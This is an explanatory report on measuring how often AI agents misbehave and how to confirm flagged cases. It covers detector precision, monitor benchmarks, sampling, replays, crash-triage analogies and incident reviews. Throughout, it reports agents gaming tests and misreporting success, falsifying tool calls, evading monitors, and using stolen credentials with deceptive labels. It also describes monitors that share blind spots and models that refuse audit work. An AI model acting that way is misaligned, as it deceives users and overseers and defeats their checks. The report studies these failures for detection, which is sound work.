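If an agent deleted a failing test in 100 of 10 million logged interactions, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag 90 of those 100 cases. It would also flag 1% of the other 9,999,900 interactions, or about 100,000, so only about one flag in 1,100 would be real.

The general formula is:

```
                        prevalence × recall
precision = ------------------------------------------------
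            prevalence × recall
              + (1 - prevalence) × false positive rate
```

When the behavior is very rare, precision depends almost entirely on the false positive rate. Raising recall to 100% would add only ten real cases to a set of flags that includes 100,000 false ones. For half the flags to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about nine in every million harmless interactions.

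A second detector can check what the first one flagged, and a third can check what is left. If all three are equally good and make their mistakes independently, the false alarms shrink quickly:

| After stage | Real cases left | False flags left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | about 100,000 | 0.09% |
| 2 | 81 | about 1,000 | 7.5% |
| 3 | 73 | about 10 | 88% |

Layered detection is attractive because a person could read the remaining 83 sessions in a few days, but it misses 27 of the 100 real cases.

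In practice, the behavior can be even rarer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for break-ins in which Claude reviewed 2.3 million transcripts for each incident it found.

### Why a second opinion helps less than it should

The table assumes that a harmless session flagged by the first detector is no more likely than other harmless sessions to be flagged by the second. In practice, some harmless sessions look suspicious to every detector. For example, an agent may delete a test because the user asked it to 200 messages earlier, and any detector that misses the request will flag the deletion as unauthorized.

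Say 20,000 of the harmless interactions are like this. Each detector flags 90% of them and about 0.8% of the rest, which still makes a false positive rate of 1% overall. Measured on the whole log, these detectors look exactly as good as the independent ones. Used in sequence, they do far worse:

| After stage | False flags if errors are independent | False flags if all stages share the weakness |
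|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 100,000 | about 100,000 |
| 2 | about 1,000 | about 16,900 |
| 3 | about 10 | about 14,600 |

The third stage removes almost no sessions, because most of those that reach it are ones that all three detectors wrongly flag. Even with 73 real cases among them, precision would be about 0.5% instead of 88%.

If all three detectors have the same blind spot and miss the same ten of 100 real cases, the other 90 pass every stage. Recall is then 90%, higher than the 73% in the independent example, but adding more detectors with that blind spot won't find the missing ten.

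Reviewer models can easily make the same mistakes because they read the same log, often follow the same written criteria, and may come from the same company. In its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. Three reviewers with that tendency would all accept the same plausible excuse. A stage that checks different evidence, such as the deleted test file itself, is likely to help more than another reading of the log. A developer can check for shared errors by measuring the second stage's false positive rate on harmless sessions that the first stage flagged, rather than on harmless sessions in general.

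### How good AI auditors are

Hall and Thompson measured the two kinds of error on MALT, METR's collection of transcripts from agents working on its benchmark tasks. Human reviewers labeled a subset of the transcripts for misbehavior in 2025. Hall and Thompson repeated METR's original test with two of the models METR had used, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones. They also wanted to test Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both refused to label the logs.

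At a false positive rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all reward hacking and around 80% of sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. All the auditors recognized one blatant case, in which OpenAI's o3 was asked to build a system for solving a programming problem and found that it shared a software library with the grading program. It edited the scoring function to accept every answer, and wrote in its reasoning that the official scorer would now give it 100%. Some auditors missed subtler cases.

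The sandbagging result is the weaker evidence about real use because most of the transcripts were artificial. Someone had told a model to sabotage its task and then removed those instructions from its reasoning. A model that sandbagged without being told to might leave different signs.

OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. An auditor with a 5% false positive rate and nearly full recall would produce that ratio if about 3% of sessions contained reward hacking. If only one session in 10,000 contained it, the same auditor would raise about 500 false alarms for each catch.

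Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common a behavior is on average. The estimate can tolerate unreliable flags because a developer who knows how often the auditor errs can subtract the expected false alarms from the total number of flags, without knowing which ones are false.

### The trade-off between misses and false alarms

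Most detectors give each session a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which a session is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but also flags more harmless sessions. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off across models in *AutoMonitor-Bench*. They assembled 1,505 pairs of answers to the same request, one with misbehavior and one without, and asked 22 models to judge each answer. Most of these models were fairly cheap to run, since a monitor has to read a lot of text.

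Models that missed fewer cases tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of -0.54. Because this correlation is moderate, choosing a better model can reduce both errors to some extent. The share of missed cases ranged from under 10% to about 70%.

The monitors' accuracy also depended on the kind of misbehavior. They most easily detected open violations of safety rules and permissions. They often missed sycophancy, where a hint in the prompt had pushed the model toward a wrong answer, and rarely raised false alarms about it. When Yang and colleagues required monitors to quote evidence for any misbehavior they reported, the monitors missed fewer safety violations but flagged many more harmless answers. The researchers suspect that the requirement makes monitors more likely to overinterpret quotable phrases. This is a little discouraging, because asking for evidence is an obvious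 way to make a reviewer more careful.

After training on safety violations in code, a small open model used as a monitor missed none of those violations in the test, compared with 59% before, and falsely flagged only 3% of the harmless answers. But the trained model missed 86% of the cases in which code exploited a loophole in the task. So a developer can't assume that a monitor's recall on one behavior holds for another.

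Half of the benchmark's answers contain misbehavior. In the log of 10 million interactions, even the specialized monitor's 3% false positive rate would produce about 300,000 false flags.

### Correcting the flag rate

Medical researchers have long had the same problem with screening tests. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the usual correction in 1978. The share of sessions that a detector flags is made up of real cases it caught and harmless sessions it flagged by mistake:

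```
flag rate = prevalence × recall
            + (1 - prevalence) × false positive rate
```

Solving for prevalence gives the Rogan-Gladen formula:

```
             flag rate - false positive rate
prevalence = -------------------------------
              recall - false positive rate
```

An auditor with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% might flag 6.5% of a company's agent sessions. The estimated prevalence is then (0.065 - 0.05) / (0.80 - 0.05), or 2%. About three-quarters of the flags are false, but the prevalence estimate is still correct if the recall and false positive rate are accurate.

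The false positive rate has to be accurate, however:

| True false positive rate | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 4% | 3.3% |
| 5% | 2.0% |
| 6% | 0.7% |
| 7% | -0.7% |

An error of one percentage point in the false positive rate changes the estimate by more than half, and a larger error can make it negative. Recall matters less. If it were 70% instead of 80%, the estimate would rise only from 2% to 2.3%. To measure a 5% false positive rate to within half a point, people would need to check about 7,300 harmless sessions, and the estimate would still range from 1.3% to 2.6%.

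The method fails for rare behaviors. In the log of 10 million, the 100 real cases raise the flag rate from 1% to 1.0009%. If the true false positive rate were 1.001% instead of 1%, the formula would report twice as many cases as there are. Measuring the false positive rate that precisely would require checking about 380 million sessions, 38 times the size of the log. Hall and Thompson's conclusion therefore applies to behaviors that occur in a few percent of sessions, and much less to those that occur in one session in 100,000.

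The error rates also have to be measured on traffic similar to the traffic being studied. Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged the statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, so their false positive rate would rise whenever more players used Claude. A prevalence estimate corrected with the old rate would then rise too, even if harmful conversations were no more common.

### Sampling by level of suspicion

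Alternatively, people or a reviewer the developer trusts can read a random sample and count the real cases. This count needs no correction for the detector's errors, but a plain random sample is inefficient when the behavior is rare. If one session in 1,000 contains the behavior, reading 3,000 sessions carefully will turn up about three cases.

Stratified sampling makes better use of the same work. The developer divides the log into groups, called strata, by how suspicious the detector finds each session, and reads a larger share of the suspicious ones. The cases found in each stratum are then scaled up by that stratum's own sampling rate. With a log of a million sessions and 3,000 readings, the result might be:

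| Detector's score | Sessions | Read | Real cases found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 400 | 24 | 600 |
| Medium | 90,000 | 800 | 2 | 225 |
| Low | 900,000 | 1,800 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 26 | 825 |

The scaled total gives a prevalence of about 0.08%. Dividing the raw finds by 3,000 would give 0.9%, ten times too high, because the sample heavily overrepresents suspicious sessions.

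Sessions with high scores were 20 times as likely to be read as those with low scores, but most of the readings were of low-scoring sessions. The low-scoring group is so large that a few cases in its sample would have changed the total greatly, since each would have added 500. OpenAI's random sample of activity that its probes did not flag serves the same purpose as the low-scoring group.

The low group could still contain cases even though none appeared among the 1,800 sampled sessions. If the true rate in a group is p, the chance that n random sessions include no case is (1 - p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n sessions without a case, the rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence (the "rule of three"). For the low group, the limit is 3/1,800, or 0.17%, which would mean 1,500 sessions with the behavior. The 825 estimated cases could therefore be well under half of the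 total.

By the same rule, a developer who wants to show that a behavior occurs in fewer than one session in 100,000 would have to read 300,000 random sessions and find no cases. The rule holds only if the reader recognizes every case. If the reader recognizes 60% of cases, the upper limit rises from 3/n to 5/n.

### Coding agents in two datasets

Few organizations have published rates of misbehavior in ordinary use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined about 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, a research organization that makes tools for studying agents. Some sessions came from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work.

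Zhang looked for two behaviors. In "overselling success", the agent makes its work sound more complete or better checked than it is. In "monitor evasion", it weakens monitoring or review without the user's permission, for example by merging code into the main version of a program. One agent had to convert a set of tests and couldn't get one of them to work. It deleted that test, noted the deletion in its reasoning, and then told the user "Integration Tests Converted" with a green check mark.

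A reviewer model judged each transcript against detailed written criteria. Claude Fable drafted the criteria from a short description and annotated examples, and Transluce's staff revised them by hand. For each session, the model recorded whether the behavior was present, whether this was a "tough call", and whether the case was severe. A severe case had to meet at least one of two conditions:

- Flagrant: the behavior was blatant and persistent, or the transcript showed malicious intent.
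- Consequential: it had significant results, such as damage that is hard to reverse or unreviewed code in a live product.

The rates of severe cases differed greatly between the datasets:

| Dataset | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.9% of 4,990 sessions | 1.8% of 4,788 sessions |
| Transluce's own sessions | 0.0% of 3,671 sessions | 0.1% of 3,627 sessions |

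The first column amounts to about 95 sessions in SWE-chat and at most one at Transluce, so chance can't explain the gap. Pooling the datasets would give a monitor evasion rate of about 1.1%, which doesn't match the rate in either dataset.

The reviewer model flagged so few of Transluce's coding sessions as severe that its false positive rate there can hardly be much above 0.1%. This makes it more likely that most of the cases it flagged in SWE-chat are real, although that dataset may contain kinds of harmless session that Transluce's lacks. The reviewer's recall is less certain, because Zhang took particular care to avoid false positives among severe cases, and strict criteria tend to miss borderline ones.

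The two groups of users may have used different models, tasks or instructions, and any of these could explain the gap. Zhang warns against comparing the models in the data, because each worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. The figure of "around 2%" is therefore a fair description of SWE-chat but a poor prediction of the rate among another company's agents.

### Rates in ordinary conversations

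*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads someone to a distorted view of reality, to value judgments that aren't their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. A Claude model graded the conversations. Severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality appeared in about one conversation in 1,300, compared with about one in 2,100 for value judgments and one in 6,000 for actions. Milder forms were much more common, at roughly one in 50 to one in 70.

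These figures measure the potential for harm, so they don't show how many people were harmed. The rarest category is the most vulnerable to classifier error. If the grading model wrongly labeled one in 6,000 harmless conversations as severe, that would produce the reported rate for actions even with no real cases. Anthropic compared the model's grades with human ones, but a few hundred comparisons can't rule out an error that rare. By the rule of three, finding no false alarms in 300 harmless conversations would only give a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the false positive rate. The order of magnitude is probably more reliable than the exact rates.

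OpenAI published comparable figures in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. It estimated that each week about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people. About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the numbers considerably.

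The rate also depends on whether it is measured per user or per message. The estimate for psychosis or mania was 0.07% of weekly users but 0.01% of messages, because most people send many messages a week. A developer who compares one company's rate per user with another's rate per message will draw the wrong conclusion.

OpenAI's percentages describe the state of the users, whereas misbehavior would be a harmful answer from the model to one of them. On a set of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI judged that 91% of an updated GPT-5's answers met its standards, up from 77% for the previous version. Multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million people would not give the number who received a bad answer, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty. The standard is also somewhat uncertain, since clinicians who rated the model's answers agreed with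 one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

### When few alarms mean that a failure is rare

A quiet detector is reassuring only if it would probably have raised an alarm had the failure been common. Say a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model often conceals its errors. If it did, a good monitor would have a 95% chance of raising the alarm within a week. After a quiet week, the developer can lower the 10% to about 0.6%. If the monitor had only a 30% chance of noticing, the same quiet week would lower it only to about 7%. (For simplicity, both figures assume that the monitor never raises a false alarm.)

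A lack of flags is also not evidence that misbehavior was absent unless the detector was running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on those chats from May 2025 until April 2026. These classifiers look for misuse, but the same problem applies to detectors of misbehavior. Anthropic's first search for break-ins similarly missed the fourth incident because it left out the transcripts that contained it.

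Test results can also mislead because a model may recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it otherwise would. If it does, even thousands of clean test sessions are weak evidence about ordinary use, however carefully somebody reads them. The rule of three doesn't help, because it applies only to a random sample of the sessions the developer wants to know about.

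In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Its main disagreement was about the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment, the tests and audits meant to reveal whether the model pursues unintended goals. METR thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. It also knew of some minor misbehavior that the assessment had missed, and suspected that there was more. Even a few known misses show that an assessment's recall is below 100%, but estimating the recall requires a proper sample.

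METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence against failures that are both common and easy to notice, but much weaker evidence against subtle ones, such as small errors slipped into code, which might take months to discover.

In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report bases this partly on experience with earlier models and partly on its alignment assessment, and lists evaluation awareness among the limitations.

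Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They also thought the risk was probably low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic's monitoring looked weaker to them after they saw some examples withheld from the public version. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

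Jurkovic and colleagues accepted the low estimate mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. That reason will weaken as models become more capable, even if the number of alarms stays the same.

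## How is a flagged case confirmed as a real failure?

A flagged conversation may have an innocent explanation, such as a user who asked for a story about a lying robot. Somebody has to rule out such explanations before the developer tries to fix the model. Software crash reports need similar checks. If a program crashed because a memory chip in the customer's computer altered a single bit, the vendor's programmers can search the code for weeks without finding anything to repair.

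### Crashes that no code change can fix

*Checking minidumps for memory corruption* (2018) describes some Firefox crashes that made no sense to the developer investigating them. About 25 reports a day had the same signature, but the program was failing at different places in the function and in different ways. The developer opened one report's minidump in Microsoft's debugger, and the !analyze command found the cause:

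```
byte in the original program file   89  =  1000 1001
byte in the user's memory           a9  =  1010 1001
```

One bit had changed from 0 to 1. This turned an instruction into a different, longer one, so the processor also misread the bytes that followed and tried to use a nonsensical address. The debugger can detect such changes because the minidump includes about a thousand bytes of memory around the failing instruction, and Mozilla keeps the original program files for comparison. Every other report the developer checked under that signature also contained corrupted memory, so there was no bug to pursue.

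Nightingale, Douceur and Orgovan (2011), in *Cycles, Cells and Platters*, used the same kind of comparison to measure how often faulty hardware crashes Windows. They followed about 950,000 PCs for eight months in 2008 and counted three kinds of failure that they could confidently blame on hardware. These are the results for computers that ran for at least 30 days in total:

| Failure | Chance of a first crash | Chance of a second after the first | Chance of a third after the second |
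|---|---|---|---|
| Processor reports an internal error | 1 in 190 | 1 in 2.9 | 1 in 1.7 |
| One wrong bit in memory | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 2.0 |
| Disk fails to deliver essential data | 1 in 270 | 1 in 3.5 | 1 in 1.7 |

After one such crash, a computer was roughly 65 to 140 times as likely to have another. A vendor that can link reports from the same machine can therefore recognize bad hardware by a run of seemingly unrelated crashes.

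Among computers with at least five days of running time, overclocking (running a processor faster than its rated speed) raised the chance of a processor crash from 1 in 400 to 1 in 21 for one manufacturer's chips, and from 1 in 390 to 1 in 86 for another's.

The memory figure is almost certainly too low, because it covers only the 1.5% or so of memory that holds the operating system's core code. Nightingale and colleagues chose this area because they knew what it should contain and because software can't normally write to most of it. They also counted only single-bit errors. If a faulty device had overwritten a byte at random, the result would usually differ from the correct value in several bits, since only 8 of the 255 possible wrong values differ in just one. In the reports, single-bit errors were more than six times as common as multi-bit errors, which suggests the memory itself was at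 fault.

The study could not estimate what share of all crashes hardware causes, because most hardware faults look just like software faults in a report. In 2026, Mozilla engineer Gabriele Svelto estimated the share for Firefox. About 25,000 of roughly 470,000 crash reports in one week, or about 5%, showed signs of a flipped bit. Svelto suspects the true number is about twice as high, which would mean hardware causes up to 10% of Firefox crashes, or around 15% excluding crashes from running out of memory and other resources.

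Mozilla's test looks at the address that the program tried to use. The code, which docs.rs publishes as *minidump-processor 0.26.1*, flips each bit of that address in turn and checks whether the result would have made sense. Here is an invented example with shortened addresses:

```
address the program tried to use    2041a0   (not in use)
same address with one bit flipped   0041a0   (holds the program's data)
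```

An ordinary bug could produce an address like this by coincidence, so a match is only grounds for suspicion. Firefox can also run a quick memory test after a crash, and this test found one hardware fault for every two crashes that Mozilla had attributed to flipped bits. That is strong support, since the test takes at most three seconds and checks at most one gibibyte of memory. The doubling from 5% to 10% is more of a judgment call. The share of users whose machines have bad memory is also smaller than the share of crashes it causes, because those machines crash more often.

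A developer of a widely used phone app replied to Svelto with a rule for new releases, "one crash is zero crashes". It means nobody should investigate a new crash until it has happened twice. A model developer can't safely ignore a case that has happened only once, but can often find out whether it would happen again.

### Replaying a case

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same request can therefore produce a good answer one time and a harmful answer the next.

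A bad result that doesn't recur on replay can still be a real failure, because the model itself gave the harmful answer some probability. If an agent deletes a failing test in one of every 10,000 sessions of a certain kind, a million such sessions will include about 100 deletions. A few replays that go well can't rule out a failure this rare, so the developer should replay the case many times and report how often it fails.

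To do this, the developer restores everything the model had received up to some point in the session, including its instructions and the results of its tool calls, and lets the same version of the model continue from there. Replaying the invented refund session might give:

| Starting point | Replays | Test deleted | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | 200 | 3 | 1.5% | 0.3% to 4.3% |
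| After the first failed repair | 200 | 46 | 23% | 17% to 29% |

The first rate is the better estimate of how often users with this request will have the problem. The second suggests that the agent is much more likely to cheat once a repair has failed, which gives the developer something specific to work on. If none of 200 replays had failed, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, by the rule of three.

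Agents are harder to replay than chatbots. Recorded tool results are enough only until the agent issues a command it did not issue in the original run. After that, the developer needs a working copy of the files, programs and network the agent was using.

Outside investigators also need access to the model. The Decoder reports that METR wants them to be able to run every model involved in an incident and reproduce the behavior in similar situations. METR could not do this for the Hugging Face break-in, as its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted, so METR could read what these agents had done but not measure how often they would do it again.

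### Role-play, red-teaming, ambiguity and missing context

Replays also help to test innocent explanations, because the developer can change one part of the context and leave the rest alone.

Fiction is a common source of false positives. If a user asks for a story in which a ship's computer lies to its crew, a detector for deception may flag the lie. The developer can ask the model the same question outside the story and see whether it still answers falsely. The developer can also check whether anything changed outside the text, such as a file or a payment. The agent's own account isn't enough, since Claude Mythos 5 described a real attack as a simulation.

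Red-teaming, in which staff deliberately provoke a model, also triggers alerts. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts from tens of millions of sessions over five months, and many of them came from red-teaming. The simplest test is to compare the account and time of the flagged session with a register of planned exercises. The model should not have access to the register, because it might then behave differently. A failure during an exercise can still reveal a real weakness, but it should not count toward the failure rate in ordinary use.

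A failure is harder to confirm when the instructions were ambiguous. In the invented case of the teacher who asked an agent to "tidy up the grades", the agent deleted the older ones. The developer can show several people the request without the outcome and ask what they would have done. If they all say they would have sorted the grades, the agent misread a clear request. If some would have deleted them, the wording was at least partly the cause, though the agent should probably have asked before doing something irreversible. The developer can also replay the session with a clearer request to see whether the deletions stop.

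Sometimes the log doesn't include the explanation for a flagged action. A user may have approved a deletion in an earlier session, or a project's instructions may allow it. The reviewer should get the complete history and, if possible, ask the user.

The log can also be incomplete or false. Some of METR's transcripts lacked stretches of activity because the agent's working environment had been reset. One agent was confused by messages it had written itself during a period that a reset had erased. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, agents had also falsified tool calls. One command should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". METR found only small, obvious trials of this technique, but they show that investigators may need to check a transcript against a record the agent cannot alter. The Firefox developer similarly needed the original program file to see that the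 user's memory was wrong.

### Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs

A model can also seem to misbehave because of a fault in the servers that run it. In August and September 2025, three such faults affected Claude at the same time. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives an unusually detailed account of them:

| Fault | Began | Effect | Models | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | August 5 | Sent requests to servers set up for contexts of up to a million tokens | Sonnet 4 | Corrected on September 4 |
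| Corrupted output | August 25 | Sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Reversed on September 2 |
| Compiler bug | August 25 or 26 (the postmortem gives both dates) | Sometimes dropped the most probable token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Reversed on September 4 for Haiku 3.5 and September 12 for Opus 3 |

Users began to complain about worse answers in early August. Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, because the routing error affected only about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed work among its servers made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

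The reports also seemed to contradict one another. After a request went to the wrong server, the same user's next messages were likely to go there too, so some people had persistent trouble while others noticed nothing. The other two faults caused different symptoms on different models. Anthropic writes that the combined effect looked like "random, inconsistent degradation".

Its evaluations did not show the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The error may also have affected too few requests to noticeably change the overall score. If a misrouted request was 10 percentage points more likely to fail, an error that affected 0.8% of requests would lower the overall success rate by only 0.08 points. On a test of 1,000 questions with a success rate of 80%, chance alone moves the score by about 1.3 points. Even at the 16% peak, the drop would have been only 1.6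 points. Comparing the two groups of servers directly would have revealed the full 10-point gap with a few hundred requests from each. Grouping failures by server is therefore a good test for this type of fault, much as grouping crashes by machine is for bad memory.

Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. It gives few details of how its engineers traced the routing error, but says they did not immediately connect the surge in complaints on August 29 with the change made that day. The company's privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Users' specific descriptions and examples helped engineers isolate the faults. The corrupted output was the easiest to recognize, since some users who wrote in English got a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

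The hardest bug to pin down was in the compiler, which translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. Claude runs across several chips, which must all arrive at the same most probable next token. In December 2024, engineers noticed that this token occasionally disappeared because some calculations used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens quickly. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results. Whether it failed could depend on which operations ran before it or even on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

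Engineers first saw the bug in Haiku 3.5, then noticed that complaints about Opus 3 fitted the same pattern. They could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. A short piece of code that triggered the bug gave correct results on an ordinary processor, which is evidence that the chip's software was at fault and not the model. Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, and its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), marked the case as resolved on September 17.

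Anthropic now tests for unexpected characters before it releases a change and has developed more sensitive evaluations. It also planned to run quality evaluations continuously on the servers that customers use. Something similar happened again in the spring of 2026, however, this time in the software around the model:

- On March 4, The Decoder reports, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make it faster. It reversed this on April 7 after users complained.
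- On March 26, it released a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once, after an hour's break. A bug cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude "seem forgetful and repetitive", in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes.
- On April 16, it added an instruction to be less wordy, which made Claude's code worse. It removed the instruction four days later.

The complaints were again hard to distinguish from normal variation, and Anthropic could not at first reproduce the problems through its own use or its evaluations. A reviewer who saw only the conversations might have concluded that the model had learned to ignore earlier instructions, but retraining it would not have helped. The developer was responsible for repairing these faults, unlike a customer's bad memory chip.

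### AI reviewers at METR

People can check a few dozen cases by hand, but a large incident may leave far more material. For its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, METR sent two employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to OpenAI for a total of six days. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens long, and the agents had also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI provided the API credits (prepaid access to the model), worth about $400,000, for free.

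The team searched all the transcripts for 12 kinds of behavior, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. In each search, the model read every part of every transcript, listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then studied the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and wrote a report. The investigators checked as much as they could by hand, but the agents produced well over a thousand pages.

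These agents made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception found none of the falsified tool calls. A later search found 96 transcripts with such calls but missed one by the agent that had founded the message board.

One case illustrates GPT-5.6 Sol's tendency to side with the agent it was reviewing. An agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face and labeled it "Temporary CI network diagnostics; do not merge". The reviewing agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked a second reviewing agent, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

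METR noticed no specific lies from its reviewers but could not rule out that they were deliberately misleading it. The concern is reasonable because about 5% of the agents in the attack were themselves copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether a model can fairly audit others from the same company.

The results are more trustworthy where METR could compare them with known facts. For example, its agents had to estimate when each action took place, and the median error was 12 seconds in the about 139,000 cases where the true time was available. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes. METR had no comparable facts for checking whether an agent had meant to deceive someone.

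METR believes a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but it also says the investigation would have been infeasible without AI in the time available. For the most important cases, a sensible compromise is to have models find the evidence and people read the original passages before reaching a verdict.

### How often human reviewers agree

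People disagree about these cases too. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI disagreed with each other roughly a quarter of the time, even though they were trained in the subject.

Simple percentages of agreement can be misleading when most cases are harmless. Suppose two people read the same 100 sessions and each finds five cases of misbehavior, but only two cases are on both lists. They agree on 94 sessions, because they also agree that 92 are harmless. Yet they disagree about six of the eight sessions that either of them flagged. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

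```
         observed agreement - agreement expected by chance
kappa = ---------------------------------------------------
               1 - agreement expected by chance
```

Two people who each picked five of 100 sessions at random would agree on 90.5% of the 100 on average (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95). Kappa is therefore (0.94 - 0.905) / (1 - 0.905), or about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If the clinicians gave yes-or-no verdicts and each approved half of the answers, their agreement of 71% to 77% would give a kappa between 0.42 and 0.54.

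Some disagreement comes from loose definitions, which affect AI reviewers as well. METR's final search found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches gave estimates of around 50% because they used looser criteria and counted some other ways of cheating the scoring system.

Disagreement among people also limits how accurately anyone can measure an AI reviewer's performance. If the people who labeled Hall and Thompson's transcripts had overlooked misbehavior in 2% of the sessions they marked as harmless, a perfect AI reviewer would appear to have a false positive rate of 2%.

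A developer can reduce the problem by having two people judge each important case before seeing each other's verdict or the model's, and having a third settle disagreements. Dividing the verdict into smaller questions also helps. Two reviewers of the refund session should easily agree that the agent deleted a test and that the user had not asked for this. They may still disagree about how serious it was.

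## Which failures should be dealt with first?

A model developer has to estimate how bad each kind of failure is, as well as count how often it happens, because the harm from misbehavior ranges from a wasted minute to a wiped database. Software crashes can be triaged largely by count because most do about the same harm. The program closes, and the user may lose some work.

### How vendors rank crashes

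The simplest method is to rank buckets by the number of reports in each. Bucketing errors distort these counts, and so do individual computers that crash repeatedly. Counting distinct users instead of reports removes the second problem if the vendor can tell which reports come from the same machine.

Neither number allows for how much people use the program. An invented example compares two versions in the same week:

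| Version | Crashes | Hours of use | Crashes per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 9,000 | 3,000,000 | 3 |
| New | 2,000 | 200,000 | 10 |

A new version of a program can have far fewer crashes only because few people have installed it, so Mozilla has measured Firefox's stability in crashes per thousand hours of use.

Vendors also look for sudden growth, particularly after a release. If a signature normally gets four reports a day, chance alone would produce 15 or more on only about one day in 50,000. But a vendor that watches 10,000 such signatures would still see a false alarm about every five days.

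Security risk can override all of these numbers. Even a crash that only one person has reported may let an attacker take over the computer, if the program tried to write to an address that came from a downloaded file. Microsoft's debugger extension !exploitable estimates this danger from the details of the crash. In *The Inside Story Behind MS08-067* (2015), Microsoft's John Lambert describes how a few crash reports in 2008, which would have ranked near the bottom by frequency, revealed an attack on an unknown flaw in Windows. Microsoft released an emergency fix, and the Conficker worm later infected millions of computers that had not installed it.

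Counting crashes also takes time, and users keep running into them in the meantime. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Which Crashes Should I Fix First?*, tried to predict the most frequent crashes early. In the crash databases of Firefox and the email program Thunderbird, 10 to 20 crashes accounted for the large majority of reports. They trained a program on the top crashes of past releases, using features such as the complexity and change history of the functions on the stack. It could then pick out the likely top crashes of a new release before the counts had built up. A language model has no functions with a change history, so its developer would need other clues, such as results from tests or from a small group of early users.

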